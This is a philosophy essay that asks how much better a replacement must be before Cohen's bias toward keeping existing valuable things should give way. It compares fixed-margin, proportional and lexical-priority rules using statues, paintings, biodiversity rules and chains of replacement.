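# How much better a replacement must be before the bias toward existing value gives way

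## Cohen's bias toward existing value and the limit he left open

The conservative bias is a disposition to keep a valuable thing that already exists even when something of greater value could replace it. The Oxford political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defended it as a reasonable attitude in *Rescuing Conservatism*, and most later philosophical work on the subject starts from his essay. Cohen conceded that a replacement may be so much better that it should take the place of what we have, but he never said how much better it must be. This threshold matters because the bias would protect very little if any noticeable improvement could override it, and would rule out changes that hardly anyone would refuse if no improvement ever could. Cohen had human beings in mind as well as artworks and his own college, so the question extends to artificial beings that might one day replace humanity.

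Cohen worked on Marx and equality throughout his career and had no sympathy for the Conservative Party. Michael Otsuka (2012) recounts in his *Editor's Preface* to *Finding Oneself in the Other*, a posthumous collection of Cohen's papers, that Cohen wrote the essay in response to a proposal that his college, All Souls, accept outside funding. Cohen finished it in 2009, the year he died. Others had persuaded him to replace All Souls with a fictional liberal arts college, for fear that readers would mock a privileged academic for defending privilege. Otsuka put All Souls back in the 2012 version and restored a short section that Cohen had cut with it.

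### The thing and the value it has

Jacob Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, quotes a passage in which Cohen describes an owner who happily replaces a fine statue with "a merely somewhat better one" that can be made only by destroying the first. Cohen objects that the owner has treated the first statue as merely "a vessel of aesthetic value". The statue bears value, and its beauty is the value it bears. Someone who cares only about beauty has nothing to object to, because the world now contains a little more of it, but someone who cared about the statue itself has lost something.

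Cohen's other example is a Tintoretto exchanged for a slightly better Picasso. In *Cohen-Conservatism revisited*, notes on a workshop where Cohen discussed the paper, Richard Chappell (2008) observes that a buyer choosing between the two paintings in advance could take the Picasso without reluctance. The reluctance appears only when the Tintoretto is already there to be given up, so it cannot come from difficulty in comparing the two.

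Cohen's claim covers things with final value, which is the value a thing has for its own sake and not for its effects. Money has no such value. Nebel points out that if you find a ten-dollar bill on the pavement and another blows out of your pocket, you have no reason for regret, because a banknote is valuable only as a means. Cohen's own word was "intrinsic", but Nebel prefers a wider term because a dress can be worth keeping for a fact about its history, such as that Princess Diana wore it. Cohen's opponent is anyone who thinks valuable things matter only because of the value they have. The classical utilitarian is the usual example, though Nebel finds an earlier version of the view in Plato's *Symposium*, where Diotima argues that the beauty of one person is the same as the beauty of another and that beauty itself is therefore the right thing to love.

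Cohen's argument against that view runs through the idea of cherishing:

1. A thing that has final value is worthy of being cherished.
2. Nothing is worthy of being cherished unless we have reason to regret its destruction as such, over and above any fall in the total amount of value.
3. People who care only about value never have that reason. When a better statue replaces a good one, their accounts show a gain.
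4. So caring only about value is a mistake, and some bias toward the existing things that have it is right.

Cohen bases the second step on the meaning of "cherish." You can acquire a painting and decide to value it until something better comes along. If you say instead that you will cherish it until something better comes along, you might be predicting correctly, but you aren't expressing a decision to cherish it. The third step is nearly true by definition, so the argument depends mostly on the first, which holds that every valuable thing merits the attitude people plainly have toward those they love, whether or not anyone feels it. Chappell finds that appealing but mentions Peter Singer's suspicion that such intuitions reveal only contingent human biases.

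Nebel agrees that we should care about the things that have value, but doubts that conservatism follows. Suppose you own one of Diana's dresses and lose it while acquiring another that she also wore and that is equally valuable in the same way. It is not obvious that you have much to regret, and you can accept the exchange without caring about value in the abstract. Conservatism therefore needs a further explanation of why respecting a thing requires keeping it.

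A reader of Chappell's notes raised a different objection, which bears on the size of the bias. The reader argued that the Tintoretto case depends entirely on the word "happily". People do give up cherished things for better ones, but reluctantly and with grief, and their grief is evidence that they cherished them. Chappell asked in reply whether people do so even for marginal improvements. Both points seem right. The argument therefore counts against a cheerful swap for a trivial gain, but it doesn't establish how large a gain would make a reluctant swap the right choice.

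Cherishing supports what Cohen called particular value, the first of his three grounds for the bias and the subject of most of the essay. A thing has particular value because it is the particular valuable thing it is, no matter who owns it or looks at it. The second ground, personal value, comes from a thing's relation to someone. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, give the example of a bride who keeps her wedding dress. It may be worth little to anyone else, but no finer dress could replace it for her. The third ground, accepting the given, is the idea that we should accept some things as they are and not try to shape them. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, quotes Cohen calling the opposite attitude, "universal mastery over everything", repugnant and "at the limit, insane".

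Cohen applied all of this to people. He imagined a man replacing his own flesh, including parts of his brain, with perfect artificial substitutes, and called the scene ghastly. He also gave two reasons for preserving human beings as they are. One, of the particular kind, is that humans are creatures with a certain form of value. The other, a personal one, is that "they are us".

### What Cohen said about strength

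Cohen comments only briefly on how strong the bias should be. His most direct remark is the parenthesis in his statement that the conservative propensity is to conserve and so not to replace, "even (within limits) by something more valuable". Reuben Sass quotes this line in *Value Conservatism and Its Challenge to Consequentialism* and asks where the limits lie. Sass also quotes Cohen's claim that we devalue what we have if we keep it only until something "even slightly more valuable" turns up. This claim rules out a bias of zero but does not establish how large the bias should be.

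Elsewhere Cohen called conservatism an "expensive taste", because conservatives give up value in order to keep things that have it. He did not say how much value they would give up.

Pugh and colleagues read Cohen as holding that the bias can be overridden, so that it may be right to bring about a new thing if its value is of "a sufficient magnitude". Chappell reports the same concession in nearly the same terms. To show the bias at work, Pugh and colleagues describe a family with an old, arthritic dog, Jessie, who are offered a livelier puppy. The family should keep Jessie even though the puppy would make the better pet. They add that this may change if Jessie is blind, deaf, very ill and perhaps in pain. But in this second case Jessie's condition has changed, while the puppy is no better than before. Her suffering gives a reason to end her life that would hold even if no puppy were on offer.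 So the example shows that the bias can give way, but not how much better a replacement must be before it does.

They add that even when replacement is right, we should still lament what has gone. The bias should therefore affect how we feel about a replacement even when it isn't strong enough to rule it out. This makes regret a poor gauge of the threshold, since a conservative should feel it whether or not the replacement is justified.

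Cohen held that justice always trumps the conservative bias, so age or charm cannot justify keeping an unjust institution when justice requires reform. This strict ranking applies only to conflicts between conservation and justice. It does not establish how much more beautiful a replacement must be to justify melting down a statue when no injustice is involved.

Cohen left the limit open deliberately. In a draft that circulated in 2007, he asked readers not to expect him to say how far practice should honour the truth in conservatism when it conflicts with other truths. He compared the problem to baking, and explained that philosophers like him mainly want to know which ingredients belong in the cake and are less interested in how much of each to use. In *The Truth in Conservatism*, Harry Brighouse (2007) endorsed the paper's basic message but objected to this part. He argued that how much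 one value weighs against another is surely a philosophical question, and that the answer is what people need from philosophy when they have to act.

The philosopher Thomas Hurka, commenting on Brighouse's post, thought that Cohen had conflated two claims. The first, that philosophers take no interest in how values weigh against each other, is false, since they regularly argue over equality against utility, or virtue against pleasure. The second, that they do not try to fix exact weights, may well be true, and Hurka suspected that they would be no better at it than anyone else. They can, however, describe in the abstract the ways two values might compare, and perhaps choose between those ways. On Hurka's view, then, Cohen had a better excuse for not giving a number than for saying nothing about what kind of rule the number would belong to.

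### Bader's inequality

Ralf Bader (2013), reviewing *Finding Oneself in the Other*, put the missing quantity into a formula. Let x be the value of the existing thing, apart from any bonus for existing, and y the value of its possible replacement. Let Δ(x) be the conservative premium, the extra weight that the existing thing gets because it already exists. Then y should replace x only if

y − x > Δ(x).

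Suppose a statue is worth 10 and has a premium of 3. A replacement should take its place only if it is worth more than x + Δ(x), here 13. A replacement worth 14 meets that condition. If the replacement is worth 12, the statue stays, and keeping it means forgoing 2 units of value. For someone with no conservative bias, the premium is zero, so a replacement worth 10.1 is good enough. The formula also makes Cohen's "expensive taste" precise, since a conservative is willing to forgo up to Δ(x) units of value to keep what exists.

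In this form, Cohen's remarks determine little about the size of the premium. Suppose the existing statue is worth 10 and the "merely somewhat better" one is worth 10.5. Refusing the exchange then requires a premium of at least 0.5. The words "within limits", together with his concession about sufficiently large gains, imply that the premium is finite. Nothing else he wrote narrows the range. A premium of 0.6 fits his text, and so does a premium of 600, which would mean keeping the statue unless the replacement were worth more than 610. Bader points out that Cohen also left open whether the premium is a function of the thing's intrinsic value, x, and if so, what kind of function. It might be the same amount for everything, for example, or grow with the value of the thing.

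It is also unsettled what sort of quantity Δ(x) is. On what Bader calls the axiological reading, a thing has additional value because it exists, and the premium measures that value. On the deontic reading, existence adds no value, and the premium reflects how we ought to respond to a valuable thing. Bader thinks Cohen intended the first, though his language often suggests the second. Cohen let the bias influence which of several existing things to save, which seems to require adding up premiums and weighing them. He also thought the bias sometimes requires us to actively preserve things, whereas we could obey a simple ban on destroying them by doing nothing. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, disagrees and takes Cohen at his word that he is objecting to consequentialism, the view that the value of outcomes settles what we ought to do. On that interpretation,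 our reason to preserve a thing is not a reason to promote value. Chappell left the workshop with a similar impression, that Cohen was disputing how we should respond to value, not how much value things have.

The choice of reading affects the arithmetic. If existence adds value, the replacement will gain a premium as soon as it exists. With the same premium of 3, the statue worth 12 totals 15, against 13 for the original. The premiums cancel out, and the conservative should make the exchange. Cohen could answer that a premium that our choice would create does not count in making that choice, though Bader doubts that this helps once the new statue exists and has its premium. The deontic reading avoids the difficulty because we owe nothing to a statue that does not yet exist. Bader finds this reading more promising, because adding value to a thing is a strange way to express the idea that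 it matters apart from its value. But the deontic reading does not specify how much better a replacement must be. Nebel, who adopts it, says only that the reason to preserve is "not absolute" and that conservatives may disagree about its strength.

On either reading, the inequality relies on the strong assumption that x, y and the premium can all be measured in the same units, on a scale where differences are meaningful. Bader thinks Cohen is committed to this because he admits that the bias is not absolute, and a consideration that other values can outweigh must be comparable with them. Outweighing does require comparability, but it doesn't require a common unit. A curator may be sure that a slightly better painting would not justify destroying the Tintoretto and that some enormously better one would, without there being an exact point at which the verdict changes. The threshold might be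 a wide band in which neither answer is clearly right, and Cohen's remarks are as compatible with a band as with an exact threshold of 13.

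## Fixed margin, multiplier or absolute priority

Several quite different rules fit what Cohen wrote, and they disagree about which things deserve the most protection. Let x again be the value of the existing thing and y the value of its possible replacement. Under a fixed margin, the replacement must be better by the same amount c, whatever the existing thing is worth, so y should replace x only if

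y > x + c.

Under a proportional margin, the replacement must be worth more than k times as much as the existing thing, where k is greater than 1:

y > kx.

Dividing both sides of y > kx by k gives y/k > x, so a proportional margin discounts the replacement's value. If k is 1.2, a replacement statue worth 12 counts as 10. Under lexical priority, no value of y is high enough to justify replacement. The name comes from dictionary order, where the second letter matters only between words that share a first letter. Similarly, value would matter only between options that preserve existing things equally well.

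In Bader's notation, the premium Δ(x) is c under a fixed margin and (k − 1)x under a proportional one. Lexical priority has no finite premium. The table shows the value a replacement must exceed under each rule.

| Value of the existing thing | Fixed margin, c = 3 | Proportional margin, k = 1.2 | Lexical priority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1.2 | no value is enough |
| 10 | 13 | 12 | no value is enough |
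| 1,000 | 1,003 | 1,200 | no value is enough |

Suppose the thing worth 1 is a mug, the thing worth 10 a decent statue and the thing worth 1,000 a Tintoretto. Under the fixed margin, the mug should be kept unless its replacement is more than four times as valuable. The statue gives way to anything more than 30 per cent better, and the Tintoretto to anything more than 0.3 per cent better. So the more valuable a thing is, the less the fixed margin protects it relative to its value. This is hard to reconcile with Cohen's complaint about people who happily exchange a Tintoretto for a slightly better Picasso, because a Picasso worth 1,004 would justify the exchange. Raising c doesn't help much. A margin of 200 would protect the Tintoretto reasonably well, but then the mug should be kept unless its replacement is worth more than 201, about twenty times as much as the statue.

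The proportional margin gives all three things the same protection relative to their value. It also means that conservatives would give up far more value to keep great things, up to 200 units for the Tintoretto compared with only 0.2 for the mug. I think most people who share Cohen's reaction to the paintings would accept that.

The two rules agree when x equals c/(k − 1), which is 15 for these numbers. The fixed margin is stricter below 15, and the proportional margin is stricter above it. With suitable choices of c and k, the rules can agree about any one case, so we can't tell which is right from a firm verdict about a single statue. We need at least two cases of very different value. A mixed rule, y > kx + c, is also possible. Its thresholds with the same numbers are 4.2, 15 and 1,203, so it protects both the mug and the Tintoretto.

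These rules need adjustment for bad things. Bader asks whether someone with Cohen's bias should also be biased against existing bad things, and the two formulas give opposite answers. Take an ugly building worth −10. With a fixed margin of 3, the threshold is −7, so the building should stay even if a replacement worth −8 is available. With a multiplier of 1.2, the threshold is −12, so a building worth −11 should replace it, although it is worse. Bader thinks that symmetry points toward a bias against existing bad things, as the multiplier implies, but warns that a run of such exchanges could lead from a mildly bad situation to a miserable one. Cohen was defending only valuable things, so the simplest remedy is to apply both formulas only where x is positive, though this presupposes a point where positive value begins.

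### Units and zero points

A proportional margin depends on that zero point even among good things. Suppose the existing statue is worth 10 and the new one 13. The ratio is 1.3, above the required 1.2, so the new statue should replace the old. Adding 90 to both values makes them 100 and 103, so the ratio falls to 1.03 and the old statue should stay. If the numbers represent only differences in value, both pairs describe the same statues, but the margin gives a different verdict for each pair.

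Temperature works in the same way. A day at 20 degrees Celsius is not twice as hot as a day at 10, since the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50. Temperature in these units is measured on an interval scale, where differences have meaning but ratios do not. Weight has a true zero, so it is measured on a ratio scale, where ratios have meaning too. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015) use the same distinction in *Value Superiority* when they define additive value. The simple formula, that the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, makes sense only on a ratio scale.

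Adding 90 to both values doesn't affect a fixed margin, because the difference between the statues is still 3. But a fixed margin depends on the unit of value. If every value is multiplied by ten, as when changing from centimetres to millimetres, the statues are worth 100 and 130. A margin of 3 was just enough to keep the old statue when the difference was 3, but now the margin has to be 30. That conversion is easy when the margin has a known unit, but beauty has no standard unit. Someone who favours a fixed margin could define it by comparing two things, for example as the difference in value between a competent copy and its original. The proportional margin doesn't have this problem, since 130/100 is still 1.3.

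A true zero may be easier to find than a unit. We can measure the statue's value as the difference between having it on its plinth and leaving the plinth empty, and measure its replacement's value the same way. The rule then compares two differences, and ratios of differences are meaningful even on an interval scale. For example, a rise of 20 degrees is twice a rise of 10 in both Fahrenheit and Celsius. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz use a related test, counting a thing as positively valuable if adding another of its type always makes a collection better. This suggests that a thing has zero value if adding another makes the collection neither better nor worse. The empty plinth seems a fair baseline for statues. For a person, the corresponding baseline is not existing at all, and philosophers dispute whether anyone can sensibly compare a life with that.

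### Which existing things to save

The size of the premium also matters when nobody is offering a replacement. Suppose a museum is on fire and the curator can save either one painting worth 100 or nine paintings worth 10 each. By value alone, the curator should save the one painting, since the nine are worth only 90 together. But if existing things have premiums, and premiums add up, the curator should add each painting's premium to its value, x + Δ(x), and compare the totals.

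Bader asks what kind of function Δ is. He finds that a fixed premium favours saving many minor things, as does a concave one, which grows more and more slowly as the thing's value rises. A convex premium, which grows faster and faster, favours saving a few great things. For a thing of value x, let the concave premium be √x and the convex one x²/100. The table gives the totals and adds a case with eleven small paintings.

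| Premium | One painting worth 100 | Nine worth 10 each | Eleven worth 10 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 90 | 110 |
| Fixed, 3 | 103 | 117 | 143 |
| Concave, √x | 110 | 118.5 | 144.8 |
| Proportional, 0.2x | 120 | 108 | 132 |
| Convex, x²/100 | 200 | 99 | 121 |

With the fixed premium, each small painting counts for 13, so nine of them come to 117 and beat the great painting at 103. The concave premium gives the same result, because the great painting gains only 10 from it while the nine together gain more than 28. The convex premium does not change the choice when there are nine small paintings, but it does when there are eleven. The eleven are worth 110 before the premium is added, but the curator should save the great painting because its premium is as large as its value. Whenever the premium changes the choice, the curator loses 10 units of value. This is what Bader means when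 he says that conservatism with a non-linear premium sacrifices value in more than one way. A proportional premium never has this effect, since it increases every total by the same percentage.

For things worth 1, 10 and 1,000, the concave premium sets the replacement thresholds at 2, about 13.2 and about 1,032, so, like the fixed margin, it gives great things little relative protection. The convex premium sets them at 1.01, 11 and 11,000. Someone who believes that humble things should give way easily, and the greatest things almost never, could therefore adopt a convex premium without needing lexical priority, but would have to let the eleven small paintings burn.

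Another problem with every premium except the proportional one is that it depends on how we count. A chess set worth 10 can be counted as one thing or as thirty-two pieces. With a fixed premium of 3 per thing, its threshold is 13 if we count the set and 106 if we count the pieces. Dividing a thing into parts also raises its total premium if the premium is concave, and lowers it if the premium is convex (provided worthless things get none). Cohen's own college could count as one institution or as a great many buildings, customs and fellowships. So anyone who prefers a fixed or curved premium also needs an account of what makes something a single thing. With a proportional premium, how we count doesn't matter as long as the values of the parts add up to the value of the whole.

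All these totals depend on premiums being amounts of value. If premiums instead reflect how we ought to respond to valuable things, as on Bader's deontic reading, it isn't obvious that nine reasons to preserve a painting combine into one reason nine times as strong.

### Lexical priority and its weaker forms

Cohen concedes that the bias holds only "within limits," which rules out strict lexical priority. Strict priority is also hard to believe, because it would require us to keep a mediocre statue even if melting it down were the only way to get a vastly finer one.

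Whether a limited bias ever gives way depends on both the size of the margin and how good the alternatives can get. If values have no ceiling, some possible replacement will be good enough to overcome even a very large premium, which is how such a premium differs from lexical priority. But if no statue could ever be worth more than 500, a fixed margin of 600 would protect every statue permanently.

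In the weakest form of the bias, value takes priority and existence only breaks ties. A statue worth 10 should then be kept if its replacement is also worth 10, but not if the replacement is worth 10.01. Cohen plainly wanted more. Still, a tie-breaker might protect more than this example suggests, because many valuable things can't be compared exactly. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz assume for simplicity that any two objects can be ranked, but they admit that this is problematic. If there is no fact about whether the Picasso or the Tintoretto is better, a tie-breaker could favour the Tintoretto, and might still favour it if the Picasso were slightly improved. But this protection depends on gaps in the ranking, so it would vanish whenever the replacement was clearly better, even if only slightly, as in Cohen's statue case.

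A more tempting compromise gives lexical priority to some kinds of thing and a finite margin to the rest, but the boundary between them is hard to defend. Great works of art might have priority, or persons, which would matter a great deal if AI successors could ever take humanity's place. Consider a line of a hundred statues, from a masterpiece to an ordinary garden ornament, each only slightly less fine than the one before. If the masterpiece has priority and the ornament does not, the line must include a statue that no replacement could justify destroying, next to one almost as fine that should be replaced as soon as something 20 per cent better is available.

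Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show how much one has to give up for protection to fade gradually along the line, with no such break. They call one good strongly superior to another if any amount of it is better than any amount of the other, and weakly superior if a large enough amount of it is better than any amount of the other. The philosopher W. D. Ross thought virtue was strongly superior to pleasure. Derek Parfit thought that a century of ecstasy would be better for him than an eternity barely worth living, in which the only good things were "muzak and potatoes". We usually assume instead that enough of a lesser good makes up for a greater one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give the example of a traveller who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen, but would presumably choose Copenhagen if that trip were long enough.

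Their first result relies on a condition they call Independence, which implies that replacing part of a collection with something at least as good never makes the collection worse. Suppose that no statue in the line is strongly superior to its neighbour. Then some number of second-best statues is at least as good as the masterpiece. If that number is ten, and ten third-best statues are at least as good as each second-best one, then a hundred third-best statues are at least as good as the masterpiece. If ten is enough at every step to the end of the line, a finite number of gnomes, a 1 followed by 99 zeros, is at least as good as the masterpiece. So if no number of gnomes could be that good, some statue in the line must be better than any number of statues like its neighbour.

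Arrhenius and Rabinowicz write about amounts of goods, not conservation, but we can apply their argument to the reasons for keeping things. Suppose that enough new value outweighs keeping a gnome. Suppose also that, at every grade, keeping enough statues of that grade is at least as important as keeping one statue of the next grade up. Then enough new value outweighs keeping the masterpiece, so keeping it has no lexical priority. Anyone who gives it priority must say between which two grades the second assumption fails, and statues of those two grades will be nearly alike.

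One can avoid this by rejecting Independence. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz describe three objects worth 5, 3 and 2, and suppose that each extra copy of an object adds half as much value as the copy before. Copies of the object worth 2 then total 2 + 1 + ½ and so on, which always stays below 4, so the object worth 5 is better than any number of them. But three copies of the middle object are worth 5.25, more than the top object, and three copies of the bottom object are worth 3.5, more than the middle one. The top object is therefore strongly superior to the bottom one, even though no object is strongly superior to the next one down.

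Even this doesn't remove every break. No number of copies of the middle object is worth more than 6, and two copies of the top object are worth 7.5, so the top object is still weakly superior to the middle one. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that whenever the first object in a finite sequence is weakly superior to the last, some object in it is weakly superior to its immediate neighbour, with or without Independence. One response is to deny that the supposed superiority was ever real, which they think may suit pleasures that differ only slightly in intensity. Another is to accept the superiority but stop thinking of it as a radical difference in value, which they find more natural on theories that treat welfare as a list of different goods.

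Neither response does much to support the view that masterpieces should never be replaced. In the example with three objects, the top object outranks any number of lesser ones because extra copies of a lesser object add less and less value. That is plausible for gnomes, but Cohen was worried about a single replacement that is better than the original. The top object is worth only 5, so one new object worth 6 would outrank it.

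### Whether every threshold is arbitrary

If lexical priority fails, the conservative needs a finite threshold, as other moral philosophers have. In *The Rejection of Consequentialism* (1982), Samuel Scheffler proposed an agent-centred prerogative, which lets each of us give our own interests more weight than other people's, up to some multiple. With a multiple of 3, a person who would lose 10 by helping may refuse unless others would gain more than 30. This margin is proportional, and because it compares a loss with a gain, it needs no zero point for how well anyone's life is going overall. But a prerogative only gives permission, so someone who gives up the 10 for a smaller benefit to others has done nothing wrong, whereas Cohen thought that someone who happily makes a slightly profitable exchange has made a mistake.

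Threshold deontology is closer to Cohen in this respect. It holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce better results, until the stakes become high enough. Schoenfield (2016), in *Moral Vagueness Is Ontic Vagueness*, gives the example of amputating someone's arm, which is wrong if it saves one other person's life and permissible if it saves a billion. She does not say how many lives would justify it. She reports an objection by Anthony Ellis and Larry Alexander, who argue that any threshold deontologists choose will be unacceptably arbitrary. Without one, however, deontologists would have to say that no number of lives could justify causing one person mild discomfort. Alexander's worry, as Hurd (2018) presents it in *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology*, is that thresholds are foreign to the theory and that its defenders add them only to escape devastating counterexamples.

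These are separate complaints, and the one about origins has some force against Cohen. His argument from cherishing gives us a reason to keep the Tintoretto but doesn't explain why a good enough Picasso should override that reason, so "within limits" can look like a late addition. Cohen, though, treated the bias as one consideration among several. If the reason to preserve something has finite weight, a threshold is just the point at which other reasons outweigh it, and it would be strange if there were none. Alexander's complaint is a bigger problem for anyone who thinks of conservatism as a prohibition on destroying valuable things.

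One objection to an exact multiplier is that nothing could make 1.2 correct and 1.21 incorrect. Exact figures in ethics tend to sound absurd, and a conservative's claim that a replacement must be exactly 1.2 times as good would too. Constantinescu, in *Moral Vagueness*, recalls that Socrates in the *Republic* puts the difference in pleasure between the just and the unjust man at 729, and contrasts this with Aristotle's advice to be content with indicating the truth roughly.

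Schoenfield's work suggests a reply to the charge of arbitrariness. A father watching his two-year-old daughter in a park may look away for one second but not for five minutes, yet it is hard to believe that looking away becomes wrong at a particular second. Some philosophers explain such cases by saying that we haven't settled exactly what our words mean, and others by saying that there is an exact limit which we can't know. Schoenfield argues that neither explanation works if moral truths are necessary and independent of how we think about them. In that case the vagueness belongs to morality itself, and there may be no exact threshold. She argues by eliminating the alternatives and doesn't positively defend vagueness in the world, which other philosophers reject. But we can answer the charge without her conclusion. Nobody infers from the missing number that the father may look away for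 as long as he likes, and the conservative's lack of a number is no better evidence that the bias has no limit or doesn't exist.

Vagueness can't settle which kind of rule is right. Suppose the correct multiplier is vague between 1.1 and 1.5. Then a replacement for something worth 1,000 is clearly good enough only above 1,500. If the correct rule is instead a fixed margin, vague between 2 and 4, a replacement is clearly good enough above 1,004. The two vague ranges don't come close to overlapping. Vagueness also does little to make lexical priority by kind more plausible. It could blur the line between statues with priority and statues without it, but protection would still rise from modest to unlimited across a short series of nearly identical statues.

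England sets a figure for wildlife habitat in its planning rules. Under the guidance *Biodiversity net gain*, most developments must increase the biodiversity value of a site by at least 10 per cent, on the site or elsewhere, so a field that scores 10 "biodiversity units" requires at least 11 after development. The multiplier is therefore 1.1, and the official scoring sets its zero point by giving sealed ground, such as a car park, no value. *How to treat irreplaceable habitat for biodiversity net gain* explains that the percentage does not apply to losses of irreplaceable habitat such as ancient woodland. Developers can get permission to destroy such habitat only in exceptional circumstances, and must agree compensation case by case. Exemptions are narrowing the rule. *Biodiversity Net Gain* (2026), a notice from the environment department, Defra, exempts sites of up to 0.2 hectares from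 6 August 2026 unless they harm priority habitat. RSPB's *UK Government weakens biodiversity rules in favour of developers* (2026) criticises a further exemption, announced in the October Budget, for housing on previously developed sites of up to 1.5 hectares. The official reasons for choosing 10 per cent have little to do with conservatism in Cohen's sense, since someone who cared only about the total amount of biodiversity could accept them all. Defra's *Biodiversity net gain for nationally significant infrastructure projects* (2026) says that new habitat often fails (reported success rates range from 0 to 74 per cent), some of it takes centuries to mature, and enforcement is imperfect, while too high a figure might hold back development. The protection of ancient woodland looks more like Cohen's view, but the guidance justifies it on the ground that nobody can recreate such habitat, and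 Cohen's bias does not depend on that.

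## What happens when replacements come in a series

A sculptor offers to recarve a statue worth 10 in stages, each of which destroys the present statue and leaves one worth 10 per cent more. With a multiplier of 1.2, the owner should refuse the first stage, because the new statue would be worth 11 and the threshold is 12. If the statue were already worth 11, the owner should still refuse the next stage, which would yield 12.1 against a threshold of 13.2, and the same is true of every later stage. Yet ten stages would produce a statue worth about 25.9, and if the sculptor could make that statue in one step, the owner should accept.

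A fixed margin of 3 has the same effect. The owner should refuse every improvement of 2 in a series, however long, but accept a single improvement of 4. Weakening the bias only changes which steps are too small to accept. With a multiplier of 1.01, about 190 steps of half a per cent add up to the same gain, and the owner should refuse each of them. The result depends on how a gain is divided only when the bias is bounded. Someone with no bias would accept both the steps and the single exchange, and someone who gave existing things lexical priority would refuse both.

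The conservative has a partial defence. The single exchange destroys one statue, but the ten stages destroy ten, each with a claim to be kept. Their premiums add up to about 31.9, twice the total gain of 15.9. Someone who minds the destruction of valuable things therefore has a reason to care about the steps as well as the result. This defence is less convincing for a college that amends its statutes a little each year, since no vote destroys anything as distinct as a statue. If its fellows vote on ten modest reforms separately, they may keep an arrangement they would gladly have given up for all ten together.

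*Against Conservatism About Value*, an essay replying to Chappell, uses a series like this to object to conservatism in general. It compares a person who lives forever with a chain of people, each of whom dies after a hundred years and is replaced by someone slightly happier. If each replacement makes the world worse, the far end of the chain must be worse than the start, even though the people there are vastly happier than the immortal. This assumes that the loss counts for as long as the replaced person would have lived. Counting the loss only once avoids this result, but the essay argues that a one-time penalty is too weak, because if the penalty is 1,000, parents should still exchange their child for one who would be happier by 1,500.

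Readers of the essay replied that conservatives should be moderates who accept replacement when the gain is large enough. That is a good answer for statues, but few parents would accept it for their children. Readers also pointed out that an immortal's total happiness over an endless life might exceed any successor's, so the end of the chain is not obviously a utopia.

The objection also depends on giving every newcomer a full premium. Suppose each replacement adds 1 unit of happiness a year, and each replaced person leaves a permanent penalty of 3 a year. After n replacements the world has changed by n − 3n, or −2n, so it keeps getting worse. If only the original person leaves a penalty, the change is n − 3, and the world is better than it was at the start from the fourth replacement onwards. But then everyone after the first person is freely replaceable, which a conservative would not want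 to say about people.

### A mistake that protects itself

Bader shows that giving each replacement its own premium causes a problem even in a very short series. Let x be worth 10, y 12 and z 13.5, with a premium of 3 for whichever one exists. While x exists, the threshold is 13, so z should replace it and y should not. If the owner wrongly chooses y, the threshold rises to 15, and z should no longer replace it. Before either existed, y was clearly a worse choice than z, but once y exists there seems to be no mistake left to correct. A multiplier of 1.25 gives the same verdicts, with thresholds of 12.5 and 15.

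This is odd, but something similar happens in ordinary life. If you should have hired Ann but hired Ben, Ben now has a claim on you, and it is no longer a sufficient reason to dismiss him that Ann would be somewhat better at the job. The conservative and the critic disagree about whether a statue can have a claim like Ben's. The mistake is also not always permanent, since a z worth more than 15 should still replace y.

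Bader's second problem is that the owner's attitude to a swap should change once it has happened. Even if y's future premium doesn't count beforehand, it counts once y exists. So the owner should dread losing 13 to gain 12, but afterwards should be glad, or at least not sorry, because the gain is now 15. Hindsight therefore can't show whether the decision was right, since the owner will end up approving of either choice, keeping x or swapping it for y.

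Chappell's workshop notes, *Cohen-Conservatism revisited*, suggest how Cohen might have answered. Chappell recalls him holding that only personal value, such as the value of one's own children, gives us reason to be especially glad that history turned out as it did. We should protect other valuable things now that they exist, but we needn't think worse of a history in which someone made something finer in the first place. On this view, y's premium gives us no reason to be glad that the swap happened.

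That doesn't fully answer Bader, because in his case somebody destroyed x. If we leave both premiums out when we look back, y is still worth 2 more than x, so the owner still has something to be glad about. Another workshop participant made a more helpful comparison. We may be glad that the pyramids exist, though nobody should have tolerated the slave labour that built them. Similarly, the owner can think that destroying x was wrong and that y should now stay. This reply works on the deontic reading, where the premium reflects what we owe to existing things. If the premium is simply an amount of value, the gain of 15 outweighs the loss of 13, and Bader's objection stands.

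Cohen also applied the bias to future things that will exist whatever we do, and Bader draws an awkward consequence from this. If y will replace x regardless, both have premiums, and if these are equal, there is no loss of particular value to regret. Suppose instead that something is bound to replace x, but we can choose whether it is y or z. It would be strange if this choice gave us a reason for regret that we lacked before. But if it doesn't, all that matters is that something replaces x, and not which particular thing does, although the theory was supposed to be about particular things. A conservative could reply that we do regret inevitable losses, as people regret deaths they could not have prevented. Cohen would then need a different account of why future things have a claim on us.

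### Whether anyone could exploit the conservative

Without the starting points, the preferences in Bader's example form a cycle. The conservative prefers z to x, x to y, and y to z. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes the standard way to exploit such preferences. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A starts with A, trades it for C, trades C for B, and then pays a small sum to get A back. They now have A again but less money, and the trader can repeat the process.

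The conservative is safe from this pump. If z is A, x is B and y is C, the trader must first persuade an owner of z to take y. The owner refuses, because they would only trade z for something worth more than 16.5. An owner who started with y would not trade it for x either, because the preference for x over y only leads someone who already has x to keep it.

In general, the owner accepts a replacement only if y > x + Δ(x), and for good things the premium is never negative, so y > x. Every accepted swap therefore raises value, and a series of swaps can't return the owner to the starting point. This holds even with fees, provided that the owner counts them in the same units and accepts only when the gain exceeds the premium plus the fee. The conservative does forgo possible gains, such as the 15.9 units that the sculptor could have added.

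Economists have proposed consistency conditions for people whose preferences depend on what they already have, and the conservative largely satisfies them. *Reference Dependence and Random Attention* (2021) describes an axiom from Masatlioglu and Ok: someone who gives up the status quo for an alternative should keep that alternative when it is the status quo and the same options are offered again. A conservative who always takes the best replacement above the threshold satisfies this. Munro and Sugden, in *On the theory of reference-dependent preferences*, allow preferences to vary with the reference point and, apart from a continuity condition, add only a ban on cycles of pairwise choice. Their theory is consistent with status quo bias. Sagi (2006), in *Anchored preference relations*, explores a condition that can rule out regretting a choice once it becomes the new reference point. The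 conservative never regrets an accepted swap in this way, because the new thing was already better and now also has a premium.

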